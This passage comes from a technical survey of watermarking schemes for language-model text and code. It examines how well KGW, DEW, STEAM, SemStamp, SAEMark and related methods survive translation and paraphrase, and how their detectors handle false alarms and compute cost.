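Schäfer and colleagues tested this by removing each part in turn. With λ = 2, the full scheme caught 43.8% of German translations at the English threshold for 1% false positives. Scrambling the token embeddings lowered this to 4.3%, and replacing the context embeddings with random numbers lowered it to 0.5%. For English paraphrases, however, the version with scrambled token embeddings caught 57.0%, compared with 35.2% for the full scheme.

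The table compares the schemes on text from Llama-3.2-3B, using the same English threshold throughout. For the last column, GPT-4o-mini compared each marked text with an unmarked one. The column shows the percentage of comparisons the marked text won minus the percentage it lost.

| Scheme | English original | German translation | French translation | Net preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 99.9% | 2.7% | 1.9% | −11.3 |
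| SIR | 97.4% | 21.1% | 18.0% | −26.1 |
| X-SIR | 91.9% | 29.3% | 21.3% | −20.2 |
| DEW, λ = 2 | 98.6% | 43.8% | 24.3% | −4.6 |
| DEW, λ = 2.5 | 99.9% | 52.1% | 29.9% | −10.8 |

DEW had the highest rates after translation of all the schemes in the study, which also included k-SemStamp, which marks whole sentences by their meaning. DEW's weaker setting also lowered quality less than SIR or X-SIR did, although a language model judged the quality, not human readers. X-SIR's lead over SIR is only 8 points in German and 3 in French, so the clusters again seem to add little to the learned split.

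### False alarms on translated text

Schäfer and colleagues' own results suggest that the English thresholds give false-alarm rates on German and French text far above the stated 1% or 5%.

A separate comparison of encoders measured DEW's AUC against unmarked texts in the same condition as the marked ones. With λ = 2, the AUC was only 0.708 for German. With the same settings, the main test caught 85.7% of the German translations at the English threshold for 5% false positives. These figures conflict if the false-positive rate for German was really 5%, because catching 85.7% of marked texts while flagging 5% of unmarked ones requires an AUC of at least 0.857 × 0.95, or 0.81. An AUC of 0.708 would mean that the threshold flags at least 17% of unmarked German translations.

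The true rate is probably even higher. If the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, the 5% threshold would flag about 60% of unmarked German translations, and the stricter 1% threshold would flag about 18%. The results for λ = 2.5 give nearly the same estimates. In French, the two thresholds would flag about 37% and 6%.

With a threshold that actually limited false alarms to 1% in German, DEW would detect about 6% of the marked translations with λ = 2 and 9% with λ = 2.5. An AUC of 0.708 still shows that part of the mark survives, which would be easier to detect in a longer text. Switching the encoder to multilingual E5 raised the German AUC to 0.794 with λ = 2, but the net preference fell to −12.1.

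The other schemes may have the same problem. Translation should erase the unbiased watermark, yet its detector flagged 17.0% of the German translations at the 1% threshold. Schäfer and colleagues don't report the other schemes' AUC on German text, so it's unclear whether DEW would still lead with fair thresholds. The test that removed parts of DEW has the same weakness, because scrambling the embeddings may also have removed the cause of the false alarms.

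### Do word fragments defeat DEW as well?

DEW doesn't need a full-word token for every translation, because fragments have embeddings too. But a fragment's embedding may reflect little of the whole word's meaning. A tokenizer might split the German word *Haushaltsausschuss* ("budget committee") into *Haus*, *halts*, *aus* and *schuss*. DEW would then score the first fragment much like "house" and the last much like "shot", even though the text is about a budget committee.

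Splitting words into fragments also reduces the context. DEW's encoder reads only the last three tokens, which is enough for a short phrase in English. In Tamil, one letter can take two tokens, so three tokens may cover only a letter and a half, and no encoder can get much meaning from that. DEW could then fail both of He and colleagues' conditions. A longer window might provide more context, but the words would still be split into fragments.

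Nobody has tested this, since Schäfer and colleagues translated only into German and French. Their closest experiment used two other models, Gemma-7B and Falcon-7B. With these models' own embedding tables, DEW detected 3.9% and 5.6% of German translations. The team then replaced the tables with one based on Llama-3.2-3B, splitting each Gemma or Falcon token into Llama tokens and averaging their embeddings. The detection rates rose to 50.6% and 47.6%.

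DEW therefore depends heavily on having a suitable embedding table, and an average of several pieces can serve as a token's embedding. However, the Llama table also seems to cause the many false alarms in German, which may explain part of the increase. In French, the new table barely changed the rate for Gemma (17.9% to 18.7%) but raised it for Falcon from 8.8% to 17.9%.

The experiment also leaves the fragment problem unsolved. If Gemma's tokenizer splits a German word into pieces, the new table gives each piece its own embedding without rejoining them. A detector could join the pieces and score whole words, but during generation the software has to choose each piece before the word is complete. Mohamed and Gubri's STEAM avoids the problem by translating the suspect text back into the original language, so the detector works on that language's tokens.

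## Can the detector recover the mark by translating back?

Translating a suspect text back into the language the model originally wrote in often restores enough of the original wording to reveal the watermark. However, that language is usually unknown, and testing each additional language increases the chance of a false alarm.

Mohamed and Gubri built STEAM to search for the right language. In the March 2026 version of their study, it caught 46% to 66% of translated texts, depending on the language, at a 1% false positive rate. It did much better than semantic clusters in the same study, but some of its results don't fit how a token watermark works.

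### Why some of the wording returns

"The population of Berlin" becomes *la population de Berlin* in French, and almost any translator will turn that back into "the population of Berlin". Each word follows the same word as before, so a KGW detector with a one-token window recomputes the original green lists and labels each word green or red as it would have in the original text.

Translating back is less likely to restore the original word when English has several words with similar meanings. If the watermark led the model to write "large" instead of "big", a French translator may use *grand*, which can translate either word, and translating back may then produce "big". The watermark works mainly through such choices, so translation may weaken it more than the number of changed words suggests.

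The positions of the returning words also matter. *Linguistic Holonomy and Statistical Watermarks* shows that if half the tokens return and the scheme uses a one-token window, about half the signal survives when the returning tokens form one block, a quarter when they are scattered at random, and none when they are every second token. A translator that restores whole phrases is therefore much more useful than one that restores isolated words.

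In the earlier example of a 200-token text with 90 green tokens, z was 6.5. A French translation should have about 50 green tokens, the number expected by chance. If translating it back restores 45% of the original token pairs, the expected count rises to 68 and z to about 2.9, which is well above chance but below the usual threshold of 4.

### How STEAM searches

STEAM works as follows:

1. The software translates the suspect text into three languages picked at random from a list of 133.
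2. It runs the ordinary watermark detector on each translation and calculates a z-score, using the chance rate measured for that language.
3. A method called Bayesian optimisation chooses the next language. It describes each language by its linguistic features, uses the scores so far to predict the scores of untried languages, and picks one that looks promising or whose score is very uncertain.
4. The software translates the text into that language, scores it and updates the predictions.
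5. After 20 languages, it stops and keeps the highest score.

STEAM changes only the detector, so it doesn't affect the quality of the model's writing. It can also check texts that were published before anyone installed it, and adding a language doesn't require a new watermark key.

The October 2025 version used a simpler correction, subtracting each language's average z-score instead of using language-specific chance rates. This correction raised the share of cases in which the original language scored highest from 38.6% to 83.5%, and raised the catch rate from 34% to 64%.

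That version tried every language on a shorter list. The newer search needs fewer translations only if the scores help it choose which language to try next. For a token watermark, it's unclear why they would. A Dutch translation of an English text contains few of the English tokens, so it should score little better than a Tamil one. If every language except English scored at chance, the search would be choosing at random, and trying 20 of the 133 languages would include English only about 15% of the time.

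### Detection after one or two translations

When Mohamed and Gubri ran STEAM on the translations of Aya-23-8B's KGW texts, its AUC was between 0.967 and 0.982 across the 17 languages. They then made the task harder by translating the texts a second time, into German, Korean or Bengali, before running the detector. Each cell gives the average AUC and the share of watermarked texts caught at a 1% false positive rate.

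| First translation | No second translation | Then German | Then Korean | Then Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource languages | 0.976; 57.0% | 0.899; 34.3% | 0.833; 22.7% | 0.864; 25.2% |
| Medium-resource languages | 0.975; 55.3% | 0.910; 34.9% | 0.890; 23.9% | 0.872; 39.6% |
| Low-resource languages | 0.976; 58.6% | 0.875; 16.4% | 0.938; 25.2% | 0.871; 32.5% |

After one translation, STEAM did equally well in all three groups, whereas X-KGW, the better of the two cluster schemes, caught between 22% and 31% of the texts. After two translations, STEAM's average AUC was 0.884, and it caught about 28% of the texts on average. Mohamed and Gubri call this robust, but a detector that misses nearly three quarters of the texts has limited use.

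The AUC also makes the results after a single translation look better than they are. If the scores of marked and unmarked texts followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.976 would mean a catch rate of 68%. STEAM's catch rate was about 57%, so a few unmarked texts probably had unusually high scores. A detector that keeps the highest of many scores would tend to produce this pattern.

The detector's choice of translator also affects the result. In the October version, Google Translate produced all the suspect texts. STEAM caught an average of 59.5% of them when it translated back with Google Translate, and 68.0% with the language model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Russian improved the most, from 51.0% to 70.0%, and only Japanese got worse. The detector therefore doesn't need the same translator as the person who translated the text. However, the comparison doesn't show what happens when the first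 translator rewords the text more freely than Google Translate does.

These experiments all started with English text. A Tamil text translated into English would be a different test, because the software would have to restore Tamil word fragments rather than common English words.

### The cost of taking the best of 20 scores

Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts, and STEAM applies it to 20 translations of each text. If the 20 results are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is

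1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

A university that checked 10,000 honest essays would accuse about 1,800 students instead of 100. Bringing the overall false-positive rate back to 1% requires each test to flag only about 0.05% of unmarked texts, which raises the z-score threshold from 2.33 to 3.29.

This correction lowers the catch rate. In the example where translating back restored a z-score of about 2.9, roughly 73% of similar texts would exceed a threshold of 2.33, but only 36% would exceed 3.29. Texts would have to be about twice as long to be caught as often at the higher threshold.

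The same problem arises when a watermark identifies individual users, because the detector has to try every user's key. Fernandez and colleagues correct for this with the formula 1 − (1 − p)^M, where *p* is the false-alarm probability for the best-matching key and *M* is the number of keys. At an overall false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, they traced 77% of KGW-watermarked texts to the right user when there were 100 users and 68% when there were 10,000. *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025) finds that, without a suitable correction, false alarms increase rapidly with more keys or shorter texts.

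The 18% figure is only a guide for STEAM, because translations of the same text aren't independent. They share names and numbers, for example, and related languages share some vocabulary. A correction that assumes 20 independent tests may therefore be too strict. *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (2025) warns that standard corrections such as Bonferroni's can leave a test with very little power to detect anything. But STEAM also directs its search towards languages with high scores, so on an unmarked text it may reach a higher score by chance than 20 random tries would.

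A safer method is to run the whole search on many unmarked texts, record the highest score for each, and set the threshold so that 1% of those maxima exceed it. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* calibrates its WinMax detector this way. WinMax also takes the highest result from many tests, since it scores a document by the stretch with the highest z-score.

Mohamed and Gubri don't describe any correction for the number of tests. Their detection rates don't need one if they also ran the full search on the unmarked texts, because the 1% threshold would then account for taking the highest score. If they scored each unmarked text only once, the comparison would favour the marked texts even without a watermark. The best of 20 random scores beats a single random score 20 times out of 21, which gives an AUC of 0.952. Their code is public, so readers can check which method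 they used.

The test set is also small for setting a threshold at a 1% false-alarm rate. With 500 unmarked texts, the five highest scores determine the threshold, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.3% to 2%. Sander and colleagues checked TextSeal's false alarms on 1 million unmarked Wikipedia passages.

*MirrorMark* (2026) reports that thresholds didn't transfer perfectly between English, Chinese and Russian, so anyone using STEAM on Tamil texts should calibrate the whole search on unmarked texts that people wrote in Tamil.

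### Detection without the original language

STEAM's most puzzling results come from tests that removed English from the candidate languages. The watermark was in the English wording, so the detector should then lose most of the signal. The table below averages the results for Llama-3.2-1B over the six languages tested both with and without English as a candidate: Italian, Spanish, Portuguese, Polish, Dutch and Korean.

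| Version of the study | AUC and share caught with English available | AUC and share caught without English |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 0.959; 72% | 0.690; 9% |
| March 2026 | 0.973; 52% | 0.962; 33% |

In the October results, detection collapsed without English, as the mechanism predicts. In the March version, the catch rate fell but the AUC hardly changed. With Aya-23-8B and ten languages, that version still had an average AUC of 0.967 and caught 45% of the texts without English.

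According to the limitations section, however, STEAM performs about as well as existing methods on unsupported languages. That matches the October results, in which Aya's AUC without English was between 0.749 and 0.783, close to X-KGW's, so the sentence is probably left over from that version. One of the new tables also repeats the October AUC of 0.670 for Arabic, next to nine new values of about 0.96.

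The outdated sentence doesn't explain how the new search could find an English watermark without translating into English. Translators leave some names and technical terms in English, and a list of 133 languages may include English-based creoles, which share many words with English. This overlap with English seems unlikely to account for an AUC of 0.967. An uneven comparison between marked and unmarked texts could explain much of it, since taking the best of 20 scores can produce an AUC of 0.952 without a watermark. But it can't explain the whole result, because chance alone would give a catch rate of only about 18%.

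Until someone repeats the experiment, the October results are better evidence that translating back recovers a watermark. In those results, translating back helped a lot when the original language was available and very little when it wasn't.

### Short and long texts

STEAM detected longer marked texts less often than shorter ones, although longer texts should be easier to detect. Mohamed and Gubri divided the texts into three equal groups by length. For Aya-23-8B, STEAM detected an average of 80% of the shortest texts, 54% of the middle group and 33% of the longest.

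They conclude that detection remains strong at every length, since even the longest texts had an average AUC of about 0.955. But detection declines with length in nearly all 17 languages. Each length group had only about 167 texts, a third of the 500, so one or two high-scoring unmarked texts could have set each 1% threshold and distorted the catch rates. That wouldn't explain why the AUC also fell, from 0.991 for the shortest texts to 0.955 for the longest. These results are therefore weak evidence that STEAM works well on short texts.

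### Cost and privacy

STEAM doesn't make generating text more expensive, but each check requires up to 20 translations. Mohamed and Gubri list Google Translate as free and put the cost per suspect text at $0.06 with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, $0.18 with GPT-5 mini and $0.22 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their figure of $0.003 for DeepSeek is the price of one translation. Checking 10,000 essays would cost $600 to $2,200 with the three paid models.

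Confidentiality may be a bigger problem than price. To use a translation service, a university would have to give an outside company its students' essays, and a publisher might have to share unpublished manuscripts. Organisations can avoid this by running a translation model on their own computers, but a weaker translator may restore less of the watermark. When Li-Chen and Kim translated texts into Chinese and back with the open model NLLB-200, KGW's detector caught only about a fifth of them. Those texts were already in English and needed only one test, so adding a search wouldn't have helped.

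The likely original language is often obvious. If most machine-written text on a French website comes from English prompts, the detector could test only the French text and its English translation. With two independent tests, the threshold for an overall false-alarm rate of 1% is 2.57 instead of 3.29. The detector would need one translation instead of 20, but it would miss text that a model originally wrote in another language, such as German.

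### Other watermarks and other kinds of rewriting

STEAM can work with other watermarks, so it should have a stronger signal to detect if the watermark survives round-trip translation better than KGW. *SimKey* (2025) derives its key from the meaning of the preceding text instead of the exact tokens, and its marks were easier to detect after a round trip than those of a version with ordinary hashing. *DenMark* (2026) presents a watermark for diffusion language models, which don't have to write from left to right. Its detector caught about 95% of English texts from one such model after GPT-4o-mini had translated them into Chinese and back, at a 1% false positive rate. These tests translated the text directly back into English, without a search over other languages.

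Translating back doesn't undo a paraphrase. If someone rewords an English text and then translates it into French, even a perfect translation back into English restores only the reworded version. Translating back also can't restore sentences that were left out of a translated summary. Mohamed and Gubri say that STEAM covers only translation and would need to be combined with another method to deal with paraphrasing.

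There seems to be no published equivalent of STEAM for source code. In principle, a detector could translate a JavaScript program back into Python and look for a watermark there. This might work for the literal JavaScript version of the price function, which keeps variable names such as `result` and `price`. But if someone had renamed `result` to `s`, the translator could not recover the original name from the program's behaviour. The watermark in a short function is also often too weak to detect even before translation, and testing several programming languages would require a higher threshold still.

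## Can the meaning of a sentence or function carry the mark?

A watermark can rely on a property of a whole sentence or function instead of its individual tokens. Such schemes work well on English text, and one of them, SAEMark, works equally well on Chinese. But there is little evidence that their marks survive translation. The only scheme in this section that seems to have published results on translated text, k-SemStamp, failed almost completely. These schemes also work poorly on short functions, because a model's different solutions to the same small task are too alike.

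### Marking by selection

Token watermarks influence each token as the model writes. In marking by selection, the model writes several versions of the next sentence without that influence. The software measures some property of each version and keeps one whose value fits the secret key. For example, the model might produce "The committee approved the budget on Monday" and "On Monday, members voted for the new budget." If only the second sentence fits the key, the software keeps that one. PersonaMark works this way, with grammatical labels as the property.

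The model wrote every candidate, so the chosen sentence is usually about as good as the others. The software can also mark the output of a commercial model that returns only text, because it doesn't need the model's logits.

Selection may also make better use of the model's choices because it compares complete versions. Le, Ritter and Goyal (2026) point out in *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* that a token scheme commits to one opening without testing where others would have led.

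### Regions of meaning

*SemStamp* (2023) uses the meaning of a sentence as the property:

1. An encoder turns each sentence into an embedding.
2. Random planes divide the embedding space into regions. Three planes give eight regions, and a sentence's region depends on which side of each plane it lies.
3. The region of the previous sentence determines which regions are valid for the next one.
4. The model writes candidates until one falls in a valid region or the software reaches its limit on attempts.

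The detector counts the sentences in valid regions and calculates a z-score as KGW does, with sentences in place of tokens. If a quarter of the regions are valid at each step, a ten-sentence text has a z-score of 5.5 when all ten sentences are valid and 3.3 when seven are. A 200-token text has only about eight to ten sentences, so losing a few valid ones can hide the mark.

Random planes sometimes separate two sentences with nearly the same meaning. *k-SemStamp* (2024) therefore groups sample sentences from one kind of text, such as news, by similarity and uses each group as a region. Both schemes also reject candidate sentences near the edge of a region, because a slight rewording could move them across it.

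Schäfer and colleagues tested k-SemStamp using the detection threshold that gives 1% false positives in English. It detected 81.9% of the unedited English texts, but only 24.1% after GPT-4o-mini paraphrased them. SynthID-Text, which ignores meaning, did better on paraphrases, at 42.3%. k-SemStamp detected 0.1% of the texts translated into German and 0.9% of those translated into French.

These rates are below the 1% that chance should produce. The rates at the 5% threshold are also too low, at 1.9% for German and 3.1% for French. This may be because k-SemStamp's usual encoder learned from English and gives most German sentences similar embeddings. Those sentences would then fall into the same few regions, and if the key makes those regions invalid, nearly every German text would get a low score. Another key could make the same regions valid, and the detector would then flag German texts whether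 or not they carried a mark.

### What a multilingual encoder would change

Even if a multilingual encoder placed a sentence and its translation close together, the mark might weaken a great deal. If the cosine similarity between the two embeddings is 0.8, the angle between them is about 37 degrees, and a random plane separates them about 20% of the time. With three planes, a sentence stays in its region about 50% of the time. The previous sentence must also stay in its region, because it determines which regions are valid. Only about a quarter of the signal would remain, and a z-score of 5.5 would fall to about 1.4. Rejecting candidate sentences near a region's edges would improve these odds somewhat.

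SemField, from Gumma and colleagues, has no regions and would probably gain more from a multilingual encoder. Its key generates a random direction in the embedding space, written ω. For each new sentence, the model writes 64 candidates. The software adds each candidate's embedding to the sum of the embeddings so far and keeps the candidate that makes the new sum point most strongly along ω. The detector adds up the embeddings of all the sentences in a text and calculates

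z = (ω · A) / ‖A‖

where A is the sum and ‖A‖ is its length. Dividing by the length means that repeating a sentence adds no evidence. The order of the sentences doesn't matter either, because it doesn't change the sum.

Gumma and colleagues tested SemField on English news with three small models. At a 1% false positive rate, its two versions detected 88.2% to 90.4% of the marked texts, averaged over unedited texts and four kinds of paraphrase. The best of the twelve other schemes on each model detected 77.6% to 81.7%.

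If a multilingual encoder gave a whole text and its translation a similarity of 0.8, about 80% of SemField's score would remain. An original z-score of 4 would fall to about 3.2, and roughly 93% of such translations would still exceed the 1% threshold of 2.33. At a similarity of 0.5, only about 35% would exceed it. These figures follow from the scheme's geometry, but Gumma and colleagues did not test translations.

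False alarms could also become more common. In unmarked text, SemField's z-score follows a bell curve only when averaged over many random keys. With a single key, texts with similar embeddings get similar scores. If a multilingual encoder's embeddings of Hindi texts all shared a component, some keys would raise the score of every Hindi text. As with Unigram and Tamil, developers would have to test each key on unmarked text in each language.

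Even a perfect encoder wouldn't help when a translator splits or merges sentences. *AliMark* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that strong paraphrasers often do both, which breaks schemes where each sentence depends on the one before. Its detector creates several versions of the suspect text with different sentence boundaries, reads a string of bits from each, and picks the version whose bits best match the secret string. This should also help with translations if the bits survive translation.

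Another approach marks units smaller than a sentence, which could suit the long sentences of written Chinese. But *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units* (2026) tests the approach only on English news and warns that other languages may need different rules for dividing the text.

Some sentence-level schemes have been tested on text translated into another language and back. *PMark* (2025) uses a round trip through Spanish but describes this test as biased and unstable in some cases. The detection rate for *DenMark*, the watermark for diffusion models, was almost the same when the translator worked one sentence at a time (94.6%) as when it worked on the whole document (95.9%). Neither result applies to text that stays in the second language.

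### How SAEMark works

SAEMark, by Yu and colleagues, replaces the sentence encoder with a sparse autoencoder, a network that researchers use to study the inner workings of language models. The autoencoder turns the model's internal activity at each token into a long list of features, at most about 5% of which are active at once. Many features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a Python function definition or the colour blue.

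The autoencoder is attached to a separate "anchor" model, which only reads the text. Any other model can do the writing. Marking a text works as follows:

1. The key seeds a random-number generator, which produces one target value for each unit of the text. A unit is a sentence in prose or a function block in code.
2. The writing model produces 50 candidates for the next unit.
3. The anchor model reads each candidate, and the autoencoder lists its features.
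4. The software reduces these features to a single number, the Feature Concentration Score, and converts it into a rank between 0 and 1 among the scores of natural text.
5. It keeps the candidate whose rank is closest to the target, then moves on to the next unit.
6. After ten units, it checks how well the whole sequence fits the targets. If the fit is too poor, it starts again, up to 15 times.

To calculate the score, the software finds the strongest feature at each token and collects these features into a set. The score is the share of all feature activity that belongs to the set. Here is an invented example with three tokens and four features:

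| Token | Finance | Voting | Dates | Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| committee | 2 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| approved | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| budget | 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The strongest features are voting, voting and finance, so the set contains voting and finance. These two features account for 19 of the 30 units of activity, which gives a score of 0.63. Real scores average only 0.142, because each token has 16,384 possible features.

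When the software looks for the strongest feature, it ignores those that are active almost everywhere, such as features for punctuation. Without this step, the AUC falls from almost 1 to 0.85.

The score measures how concentrated the activity is in the features Yu and colleagues call semantic, not what a sentence is about. A sentence about a budget and one about frogs can have the same score, while two paraphrases can have different ones. The software can therefore mark text by choosing between sentences with the same meaning. However, a translation can lose the mark even if it preserves the meaning.

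The detector calculates the rank of each unit in a suspect text and compares the sequence of ranks with the targets from the key. Before running a statistical test, it requires the range of the observed ranks to be within 5% of the range of the targets, and at least 95% of the targets to lie inside the observed range.

With ten units, 95% rounds up to all ten. For example, if the targets run from 0.10 to 0.90, the lowest observed rank must be between 0.06 and 0.10 and the highest between 0.90 and 0.94. Few unmarked texts would pass by chance, but one edit to the sentence with the highest or lowest rank could make a marked text fail.

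The detector's last step is a Student's t-test, and it reports a match when *t* is high. A t-test for a difference in averages would give a low *t* when the ranks fit the targets, so the test presumably measures correlation. If so, with ten units, the correlation would have to be at least 0.72 to reach the 1% significance level.

The same procedure can identify users. Each user gets a key, and the detector picks the key that best fits the text. It identified the right user more than 90% of the time with up to 1,024 users, and 75% of the time with 8,192. As with other schemes that try every user's key, the threshold has to rise with the number of users.

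### How many candidates are enough?

Yu and colleagues estimate how often the software will find a suitable candidate. They assume that scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0.142 and a standard deviation of 0.029, and that every target lies within two standard deviations of the average. A candidate matches if its score is within 10% of the target. If each candidate matches with probability *p*, the probability that at least one of N candidates matches is

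1 − (1 − p)^N

They treat the highest target, 0.200, as the worst case. A match must score between 0.180 and 0.220, which gives a *p* of about 0.09. The first row of the table shows this result, and the other two rows apply the same formula to an average target and the lowest one.

| Target | One candidate | 10 candidates | 20 candidates | 50 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.200 (highest) | 9% | 61% | 85% | 99% |
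| 0.142 (average) | 38% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.084 (lowest) | 3% | 28% | 48% | 81% |

The lowest target is harder to hit than the highest, because 10% of a small number is a narrower window. The worst case with 50 candidates is therefore 81%, not 99%. Most targets are easier than either extreme, which helps explain why the scheme works with fewer candidates. The F1 score was 98.0% in English and 97.5% in Chinese with ten candidates, and 86.8% and 83.6% with five.

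The formula also assumes that the candidates for one sentence vary as much as natural text does. If their scores still averaged 0.142 but had half the spread, the chance of hitting the highest target with 50 candidates would drop from 99% to about 20%.

### Results in English, Chinese and Python

Yu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct continue English web text, summarise Chinese news, solve Python problems from MBPP and follow English instructions. The table gives F1 scores at a 1% false positive rate, followed by the share of marked Python programs that each detector caught.

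| Scheme | English text | Chinese text | Python | English instructions | Python programs caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEMark | 99.7% | 99.2% | 66.3% | 84.6% | 50.2% |
| SWEET | 99.6% | 0.0% | 62.4% | 86.2% | 45.9% |
| KGW | 99.2% | 99.1% | 48.0% | 88.8% | 31.9% |
| SynthID-Text | 98.2% | 97.6% | 41.0% | 77.0% | 26.1% |
| EXP | 99.5% | 99.3% | 28.4% | 74.2% | 16.7% |

The SAEMark paper says that its method captures "language-agnostic patterns". The Chinese result only weakly supports this, because KGW and EXP do just as well without using meaning. SWEET's result of zero is unexplained and conflicts with two other studies. Two languages are also too few to show that a pattern is independent of language, and both have plenty of training data.

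SAEMark's lead on code is small and could easily be due to chance. Its detector caught 129 of the 257 marked programs, about half, and SWEET's caught 118. The comparison gives no pass rates, so it's unclear how many of the marked programs worked. On English instructions, KGW and SWEET were both easier to detect than SAEMark.

The strongest argument for SAEMark is the quality of its text. When GPT-4o judged pairwise comparisons of answers to instructions, SAEMark scored 67.6% and the next-best scheme, SWEET, scored 47.2%. On a separate five-point test, also judged by language models, Qwen's answers scored 4.05 with SAEMark, 3.97 with KGW and 4.13 without a watermark. Llama-3.2-3B's answers scored slightly higher with SAEMark than without it.

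### Editing and translation

Yu and colleagues tested SAEMark against deleting words, replacing them with synonyms, and replacing them with words that fit the context. Their appendix extends these tests to heavier editing but doesn't test one-way or round-trip translation.

The mark held up well when context-aware replacements changed up to half the words, but deletions did more damage. After a program deleted 5% of the words, the AUC was 0.949 if the deletions left the text's structure intact and 0.901 if they didn't. At 10%, the AUC fell to 0.858 and 0.825. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a detector set to flag 1% of unmarked texts would catch 16% to 21% of marked texts with 10% of their words deleted.

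KGW should withstand this better. Under the earlier decay model with a one-token window, changing 10% of the tokens leaves about 81% of the evidence, so a z-score of 6.5 would fall only to about 5.3. A mark based on semantic features can therefore be more fragile than one based on exact words.

Yu and colleagues give a reason to hope that SAEMark could survive translation. The same autoencoder features can respond to the same idea in different languages, so a feature for budgets might be active for both "budget" and its German equivalent. But the score depends on the strongest feature at each token and on how many of these features are different. A translation with more tokens could add new features and raise the score, even if each idea still activated its usual feature.

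Sentence boundaries are another weakness, because the detector compares each unit with the target in the same position. If a translator merges the second and third sentences, every later unit lines up with the wrong target.

Researchers could settle much of this by scoring a few thousand sentences and their translations and measuring how strongly the scores correlate. If the correlation were about 0.5, a ten-sentence translation would usually miss the 0.72 that the test seems to require. Nobody appears to have published such a measurement.

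### Why functions are difficult

When a task has only a few good answers, the candidates tend to mean the same thing, so nearly all the good ones land in the same region. Le and colleagues call this "region collapse." If that region is invalid, the software must either keep a bad candidate or omit the mark.

In a test on 100 good outputs for each task, using SemStamp's embeddings, different continuations of a news text had an average similarity of 0.59, compared with 0.92 for summaries of an article and 0.97 for translations of a sentence. A similarity of 0.97 is an angle of 14 degrees, so a random plane separates two such translations only 8% of the time. Grouping sentences by meaning, as k-SemStamp does, makes the problem worse.

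The SeqMark scheme first has the model write 50 likely answers and averages their embeddings. It then subtracts that average from each candidate's embedding. This removes what the answers have in common, so the planes can divide the candidates more evenly.

Le and colleagues tested this on MBPP with CodeLlama-7B. The table's last column gives the false positive rate implied by their figures for human-written code, assuming equal numbers of marked and unmarked programs.

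| Scheme | Pass rate | F1 | Marked programs caught | Human-written programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqMark | 33.6% | 80.7% | 86.0% | about 27% |
| SWEET | 33.2% | 70.2% | 62.3% | about 16% |
| SemStamp | 34.2% | 69.2% | 71.8% | about 36% |
| k-SemStamp | 34.0% | 65.2% | 71.7% | about 48% |

Unmarked code had a pass rate of 33.8%, so selection barely harmed the programs. But all four detectors raise too many false alarms to be suitable for judging a single function. k-SemStamp's F1 score is below the 66.7% that a detector would get by flagging everything. These scores can't be compared with SAEMark's, which were measured at a 1% false positive rate.

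The false alarms occur because the detector treats the whole function as one unit and checks only whether it is in a valid region. If a quarter of the regions are valid, about a quarter of unmarked functions will be in one by chance. Testing several functions from the same source would give a much clearer result. At SeqMark's rates, about 8.6 of ten marked functions would be in valid regions on average, compared with 2.7 of ten human-written functions, which gives a z-score of about 4.2.

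SeqMark's detector needs the writing model and the original prompt to recreate the 50 answers, so checking ten functions would require all ten prompts. Le and colleagues also concede that the scheme may be vulnerable to paraphrasing, because it deliberately places similar answers in different regions. Translating an answer or renaming its variables could also move it to another region. Neither they nor Yu and colleagues seem to have tested rewritten programs.

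### The cost of extra candidates

Yu and colleagues report that SAEMark is faster than KGW, with a relative response time of 1.00 at 50 candidates per unit, compared with 3.24 for KGW. However, they ran the two schemes on different software. SAEMark used a highly optimised system that generates many candidates in parallel, while KGW used a slower research implementation because the optimised systems don't support KGW efficiently. They acknowledge this and call it a practical advantage of SAEMark.

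KGW adds almost no time. Schäfer and colleagues measured 3.80 seconds per text with KGW and 3.79 seconds without a watermark on the same equipment. k-SemStamp took 56.8 seconds, about 15 times as long as unmarked text.

Parallel generation shortens the wait for SAEMark's text, but the computer still has to produce all the candidates. With ten units of up to 20 tokens each, a 200-token text can require generating 10,000 tokens, or up to 150,000 if the software makes all 15 attempts. The anchor model must also process every candidate. A company with spare capacity might not notice the extra work on a single request, but at full capacity it could serve far fewer users with the same equipment. Using ten candidates per unit would cut the computation by about four fifths, with only a small loss of detection in English and Chinese.

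Generating more candidate sentences doesn't guarantee a valid one. In Schäfer and colleagues' tests of k-SemStamp, 2.1% of sentence positions reached the limit of 100 attempts without a valid candidate. Even if each candidate had only a 5% chance of being valid, 100 independent attempts would all fail only 0.6% of the time. The candidates at some positions were therefore probably too similar to one another, even in open-ended English text.

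Marking smaller units can slow generation further, because the software has to choose one unit before the model can start on the next. The final designs in *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units* need an average of 1.6 to 1.7 rounds of 64 candidates per sentence, or just over 100 candidates. Their valid regions stay the same throughout a text, so the paper suggests training the model to favour those regions. That could make most of the extra candidates unnecessary, but the paper leaves it to future work.

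## Which signals do not depend on wording at all?

A provider can make a text traceable without influencing the model's choice of words. It can hide unusual characters in the finished text, keep a copy of everything the model writes, or attach a digital signature. These methods don't depend on grammar rules or entropy, so in principle they work in any language, and even in code where the model has only one sensible next token. But hidden characters and signatures are lost when someone retypes or translates the text. A stored copy could still identify a translation, but only if the provider keeps its users' conversations.

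### Hidden characters

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, contains many characters that look the same. The Latin *a* is number U+0061 and the Cyrillic *а* is U+0430, but they look identical in most fonts. Unicode also has many kinds of space, including some with no width.

*Embarrassingly Simple Text Watermarks* (Sato, Takezawa and colleagues, 2023) replaces every ordinary space with U+2004, a space of nearly the same width. The detector only checks whether the text contains that character. The software can also store a message by replacing only some of the spaces. "The committee approved the budget on Monday" has six spaces, so it can hold six bits. To store 101100, the software replaces the first, third and fourth spaces.

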